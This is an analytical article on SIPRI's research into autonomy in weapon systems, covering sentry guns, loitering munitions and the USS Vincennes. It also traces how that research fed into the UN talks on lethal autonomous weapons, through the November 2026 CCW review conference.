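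The study found only three models of robotic sentry gun, two South Korean and one Israeli. They were the only weapons in the study whose recognition software was designed to detect people, and it could not tell a civilian from a soldier. Two reportedly only alerted an operator, who then took control. DODAAM had designed the third, the Super aEgis II, to do everything by itself, including issuing a spoken warning. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. According to the company, every customer used that mode.

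Most loitering weapons were remotely controlled. The study identified four operational models, all Israeli, that could find and attack a target by themselves: the Harpy, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K. The Harpy, the oldest, attacks radars and always works without an operator after launch. The other three can also work under human control, and their users seem to have reserved the fully autonomous mode for attacks on air defences. Azerbaijan used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 to hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers, but an operator was reportedly in control.

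Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had all started work on autonomous loitering weapons and then cancelled it, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because of unease about letting the weapon select targets. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times.

Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded that loitering weapons were the only offensive type known to be able to find and attack targets autonomously. This is too strong, because their own chapter describes the British Dual-Mode Brimstone, an operational missile that can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles and attack what it finds without further approval. They compare it to a loitering weapon, and their conclusion holds only if it excludes guided munitions. A delegate who read only the summary would not have learned that a European air force already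 had such a missile.

### Human supervision and the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly detected that the aircraft was climbing and sending signals on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, took it for a combat aircraft descending towards them. The crew, not the weapon, chose the target and decided to fire.

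The authors present this as a case of operators trusting an automated system too little. That may be only part of the explanation, since the officers seem to have fitted the information to what they already believed. The authors also point out that poor training or a confusing display can make supervision a source of error. Requiring human approval would not have saved the airliner, because a human did approve the attack.

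Supervising a machine becomes harder when it performs most of the task. After two friendly-fire incidents involving the American Patriot missile defence system in Iraq in 2003, the general in charge asked how to keep crews alert through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Attention can start to decline after only half an hour of monitoring, and an operator who has been watching passively may then have only seconds to understand an emergency. An operator described as "on the loop" has the authority to intervene but may be in no condition to do so.

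### What drove autonomy and what held it back

Armed forces wanted autonomy mainly for speed and for operating where jamming or deep water cuts the link to an operator. They also hoped to save money. A US Air Force study estimated that having one pilot control several drones could cut personnel by half or more. But researchers on human–robot interaction cited in the 2017 study thought it premature to have one person run even a single unmanned vehicle alone. Cutting personnel this way might therefore worsen supervision.

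Of the countries studied, only the United States had an official strategy that made autonomy central to its future military strength. Since 2015 it had promoted artificial intelligence and autonomy as a way to stay ahead of China and Russia, which were considering how to respond. The authors found no declared arms race. They acknowledged that their analysis of motives relied mainly on American documents and commentary about them, so it is less informative about why other states wanted the technology.

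Many of the obstacles came from inside the armed forces. In one survey of US Air Force pilots, a third said they would rather leave the service than fly a remotely piloted aircraft. The US Navy abandoned a carrier-based combat drone programme to buy more crewed jets. Procurement offices were used to buying vehicles over decades, and the software inside could become obsolete in that time. The law on attacks and the difficulty of testing adaptive systems also limited what armed forces could field.

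Public opposition was another obstacle, but perhaps a fragile one. In 2015, 3,105 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics signed an open letter against offensive weapons beyond human control. Yet an American survey found that support for autonomous weapons rose if other countries were developing them or if the weapons reduced the risk to American troops, both of which are likely in a war.

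The study also found that civilian companies led the innovation. They had more money to spend on it. Five of the largest American defence contractors together spent about $4 billion a year on research and development, less than half of what a company such as Microsoft or Toyota spent alone. Civilian companies also had an easier task, because a hospital robot does not face an enemy trying to deceive it. Smartphones and video games had made good sensors cheap, and a small drone that could navigate by satellite cost no more than a few thousand dollars. Defence companies still mattered because they adapted civilian technology for combat, and because many civilian firms did not want military contracts.

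### How the expectations turned out

Boulanin and Verbruggen expected armed forces to adopt autonomy slowly, through small changes. They thought only a drastic change in world security and a major war between modern militaries could speed up adoption significantly. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 met that condition.

They also thought machine learning was unlikely to appear in deployed weapons in the near future unless engineers solved some of the problems of verifying it. This prediction has proved less accurate, because attack drones in Ukraine have used trained image-recognition software to stay on a target. In the best-established use, an operator picks the target and the software guides the drone through the last part of its flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Missiles have had autonomous homing for decades, but the software in these drones relies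 on machine learning.

Claims that a weapon finds and chooses its own targets need more caution. In July 2017, the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov announced a combat module that used neural networks to identify targets and make decisions. Donaldson and colleagues listed it among existing weapons with autonomous elements, though the announcement showed only what the company said it had developed. Combat footage rarely shows whether an operator or the software selected the target, because the strike looks much the same in both cases.

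The prediction about machine learning seems to have failed because the authors expected armed forces to wait for better methods of verification. Reviewers still struggle to predict how trained systems will behave, but a country under attack may accept that risk. The study included a precedent, in which the US Air Force deployed the Predator drone even though it had failed its operational tests. The authors mentioned this as an exception to normal practice, but wartime behaviour has since resembled it more than the normal practice.

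Software that recommends targets to people has also spread outside the kind of war the authors had in mind. Israel has used its Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza, against an armed group rather than another modern military. The study mentioned early signs of this, citing reports that the United States had used machine learning to search the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. But its forecast was about what weapons would contain, so it did not cover such software, which runs on computers far from any weapon.

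*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* correctly predicted that small, cheap platforms would drive the adoption of autonomy in the short term, as the drones in Ukraine show. It said that armed forces would want and need human control "at least in the near and middle term". In SIPRI's statement launching the study, Boulanin went further and said that autonomy would never completely replace humans. The drones whose operators still pick the target support the study's more cautious claim, but they cannot show what armed forces will do once the software can pick targets reliably enough for them.

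## How the studies were used in the talks

SIPRI launched Boulanin's 2015 paper at the UN in Geneva on the day the CCW parties were to decide whether to make the talks more formal. The parties agreed to hold a third informal meeting instead. The 2017 report appeared in the week the GGE first met in Geneva, and in SIPRI's launch statement Boulanin asked for more engineers, including civilian roboticists, to join the discussion.

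On 10 April 2018, during the GGE's next session, SIPRI held a side event on weapon reviews. According to Digital Watch, Netta Goussac, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, urged states to start reviews early and to consider where they would use the weapon. Richard Moyes, who ran the NGO Article 36, wanted reviewers to check that people could control the weapon in several ways, so that it would be easy to say who was responsible for its behaviour. He acknowledged that this requires accurate information about where, for how long and for what purpose the weapon will operate, which is not always available. Article 36 had already argued that national reviews could not deal with LAWS, so SIPRI's speakers included someone who did not share its hopes for reviews.

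### The eight recommendations

Boulanin and Verbruggen ended the 2017 report with eight recommendations to the GGE. Three were about the subject of the talks, three about the information delegates needed, and two about the civilian technology that makes autonomy possible.

SIPRI's researchers advised delegates to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as a category. The term LAWS led states to argue about when a whole system becomes autonomous, although their legal and ethical concerns were about particular tasks.

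They also wanted the group to stop concentrating on "full" autonomy and ask how autonomy changes the decisions people make, and when and where they make them. One reason was the American policy that machines should complement human decisions. The other was that no weapon would ever be fully autonomous, because its programming would always reflect human plans. The second reason is weak, because a landmine also reflects someone's plan, yet nobody decides to kill the particular person who steps on it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was worried about the absence of that decision. It is still useful to ask about human control, since the question applies to weapons that armed forces already have.

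The third recommendation about what the talks should cover was to look beyond targeting. Drones that coordinate their movements in a swarm can be more dangerous than the same drones flown separately, even if people choose every target. Software written to help a drone navigate by camera may also improve target recognition, so a group that followed only developments in targeting could be late to notice such an advance.

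Delegates seemed to understand little about machine learning, so Boulanin and Verbruggen asked the GGE to clarify what the technology could and could not do. They particularly wanted the group to explain how offline learning, which ends before a system enters service, differs from online learning, which continues during use. They also singled out the training of target recognition software with deep learning, a form of machine learning whose results are hard for people to interpret.

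The case studies were meant to tie arguments about law and ethics to real equipment. Loitering weapons suited this purpose because armed forces already used them to attack. Delegates could vary the surroundings, the waiting time and the operator's role, and ask when the weapon became unacceptable. They might, for example, accept a weapon that loitered for twenty minutes over open sea but not one that loitered for six hours over a town. Swarms of small drones were a harder case, because developers had tested them but nobody had formally deployed them, and one operator might have to command the group instead of each aircraft.

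Boulanin and Verbruggen also thought the GGE could learn from makers of aircraft, cars and civilian robots, who had to define autonomy, keep people in control and test for safety. One of their examples was aviation's test procedures, which could help weapon reviewers. Another, the scale that rates cars from full driver control to full autonomy, fits less well with their advice to judge each function separately.

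The last two recommendations are in tension. The first is that, to protect civilian innovation, any controls should apply late in development, when military products start to differ from civilian ones. The second is that the GGE should also hear about export controls and about safeguards that let a manufacturer disable a product, because terrorists could assemble a crude autonomous weapon from parts on open sale. Controls that apply only late in military development would do little to stop terrorists from modifying a hobby drone.

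### What reached the official texts

Campaigners cited SIPRI's work by name. The United Nations Association – UK took its figures from the 2017 dataset, but presented them in a way that was easy to misread. Official UN pages also name SIPRI, but mainly as a host. UNODA's page for the 2026 GGE lists a briefing on military procurement that SIPRI held with Canada's defence department on 3 March. This shows that SIPRI still had access to delegates, but it isn't evidence that they followed its advice.

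SIPRI's ideas are harder to trace in the texts that states negotiated. The GGE agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added another in 2019, when the CCW parties endorsed them. In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, Rain Liivoja notes that the principle on weapon reviews mirrors Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, adjusted for states that are not party to the Protocol. The drafters therefore did not need SIPRI's studies to write it.

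The GGE's 2023 report came closer to Boulanin's checklist. In it, the group asked reviewers to consider a weapon's technical performance, intended use, tasks and types of target, and encouraged states to exchange good practice. But several governments had suggested such exchanges before SIPRI published anything on the subject. Argentina and Australia also submitted detailed working papers on reviews, as did the Netherlands and Switzerland jointly. These papers show that states were interested in reviews, but not where the interest came from.

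From 2024 the GGE worked on a draft that its chair kept revising. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December version, would have states limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. Boulanin had suggested similar limits ten years earlier. The draft cites no research, so its text does not show whether it drew on SIPRI's work.

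| SIPRI's advice in 2017 | Closest match in the later talks |
|---|---|
| Discuss autonomy, not LAWS | The GGE kept LAWS as its subject but described it by function |
| Drop "full" autonomy | The 2025 draft covers weapons whose target parameters a person has set |
| Look beyond targeting | The 2025 draft does not mention swarms or intelligence processing |
| Explain machine learning | The 2025 draft limits changes that a system makes through real-time learning |
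| Use case studies | A UN institute ran scenario workshops for delegates in 2026 |
| Learn from civilian industry | The 2025 draft contains nothing on this |
| Protect civilian innovation | A guiding principle protects peaceful uses of the technology |
| Keep weapons from non-state groups | A guiding principle lists acquisition by terrorists as a risk |

The closest match is on case studies. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026) compiles realistic situations in which armed forces might use LAWS. Its publisher, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), built four workshops around them during the GGE's final session. But scenarios are a common teaching tool in law and in the armed forces, so UNIDIR could easily have chosen them without SIPRI. UNIDIR (2023) had also described autonomy as "not a binary characteristic", much as SIPRI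 did, but presented this as its own finding.

Delegates may still have learned from SIPRI's reports and seminars without crediting them, and a text that every state has to approve would seldom record such influence. The evidence supports the modest claim that SIPRI informed people who took part in the talks and that some of its ideas became common there.

SIPRI went on to work on the question of human control that it had put to the GGE. In 2020 it published a joint report with the ICRC that sorted possible controls into limits on the weapon, limits on its operating environment, and human supervision. After several governments asked for more work on humanitarian law, SIPRI ran a parallel project, and SIPRI (2021) set out the findings with a list of legal questions to help states form their own positions. SIPRI's procurement report, presented in March 2026, returned to weapon reviews because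 governments specify the operator's role and carry out legal reviews while buying a weapon.

### Does judging functions make a ban harder?

Judging autonomy by function has practical advantages for drafting rules. A rule about choosing targets can exclude autopilots but still cover a weapon such as the Harop, which works with or without an operator's control. A state also cannot avoid the rule by saying its weapon does not understand its orders.

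Campaigners wanted to ban a kind of weapon, as states had banned blinding lasers. Treating autonomy as something that varies by function and degree makes this harder, because it leaves no obvious class of objects to ban. "Autonomy in weapon systems" also includes refuelling and fault detection, so a government that wanted to delay could draw out the talks for years by raising these functions.

This objection is only partly right. A ban on weapons that select and attack people without human approval would be a functional rule and fairly clear. SIPRI's approach makes it harder to ban "autonomous weapons" as a category but does not prevent a ban on particular uses of autonomy. Under either approach, states still have to agree how much a person must do before an attack counts as under human control.

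The GGE's final report, adopted on 4 September 2026, combines a category with a functional test. It describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that operate together. Together they must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a person operating them. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that this depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended it for. A system can still be a LAWS if people choose only a class of targets and the system picks which ones to attack. The Harpy would probably qualify, since its users send it to attack radars and it finds one itself. The chair's explanation would also make it difficult to exempt a weapon just because it is defensive.

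A functional description can also make it unclear where a weapon ends. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would have fallen outside that wording, because the battery can fire without it. The GGE's chair said the new wording, "operating together", meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this. In a network, one sensor may detect the target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, so the combination that counts as the weapon can change from one attack to the next. Equipment that is not a weapon might then need an Article 36 review because it could contribute to an attack.

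### Are weapon reviews enough?

When the GGE began, the states that spoke most about weapon reviews also opposed any new binding rules, according to Liivoja, who had attended the talks in academic and government delegations. Governments that wanted a ban therefore distrusted the subject. Russia still opposed new binding rules in September 2026, when its delegate told a preparatory meeting that existing law fully applied, that there was no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should decide what form human control should take (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript).

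Article 36 made the opposite case in an April 2016 briefing paper. It shared the concerns that few states conduct reviews and that their results may differ. More fundamentally, it argued that autonomous weapons could change how much control people have over force in general, and that officials who examine one weapon at a time are poorly placed to decide whether that change is acceptable. The organization welcomed better reviews but wanted the CCW to discuss them separately, for all weapons. It also suggested making some results public and giving independent bodies a role in enforcement.

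The argument that states' reviews can produce different results is persuasive. Suppose two states review the same loitering weapon. One insists that an operator approve each attack, while the other requires only that a commander set the area and the time limit. Both could review the weapon carefully and still disagree, because no treaty specifies how much human control is necessary. Sharing their procedures might reveal the disagreement but would not resolve it.

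Reviews would still matter under a new treaty. Article 36's *Evaluating ‘meaningful human control’ in weapon review processes* (2017), published during the GGE's first session, proposed that a treaty require human control and explain how reviewers should assess it. Liivoja also calls the choice between reviews and new law a false one, because reviewers would have to apply whatever rules their state accepted, and a treaty would have negligible effect without reviews.

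Boulanin's 2015 paper partly supported both sides. Those in favour of weapon reviews could cite his view that reviews were crucial, and critics could cite his findings on testing. The paper helped the critics more as long as the other side presented reviews as sufficient. A treaty would not remove the testing problem, however, because a state that had promised to use only predictable weapons would still have to find out whether its weapons were predictable.

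By December 2025, the GGE's draft included reviews alongside other limits. Under the draft, states "should" conduct reviews when they study, develop, acquire or adopt LAWS, and again after changes that significantly affect how the weapon finds and attacks targets or what effects it has. It also encouraged states to share their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

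Paragraph 37, the provision on reviews in the text before delegates on the last day, included the word "must". Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that it understood this as restating each state's existing obligations. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the GGE had already used "must" in its 2023 report for what a review has to assess, without obliging every state to hold one.

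### From the first GGE session to December 2026

The GGE did not agree in its first years on what it should produce. In the early 2020s, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states were still considering options from a binding instrument to no further legal measures. The group's 2023 mandate, restated in CCW High Contracting Parties (2025), was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let the group draft the contents of a possible treaty without having to decide whether to adopt one.

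Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of meetings on this mandate between 2024 and 2026. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

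The GGE fulfilled its mandate when it adopted the final report. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Austria still considered the result a solid basis for a negotiating mandate. Human Rights Watch agreed in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), but thought the report understated the group's progress. The GGE asked the CCW review conference in November to endorse the elements and decide how the work should continue.

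Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the conference launch negotiations. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, writes that supporters then gave up the commitment to a protocol to try to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still provided for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both that phrase and the word "negotiate", and by half past three the text contained neither.

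The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a target date of 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that states made no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it favourably or unfavourably. The decision keeps the talks going after the old mandate expires, but Russia, the United States or any other party can still block a binding result. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW, a step Russia had called counterproductive in September.
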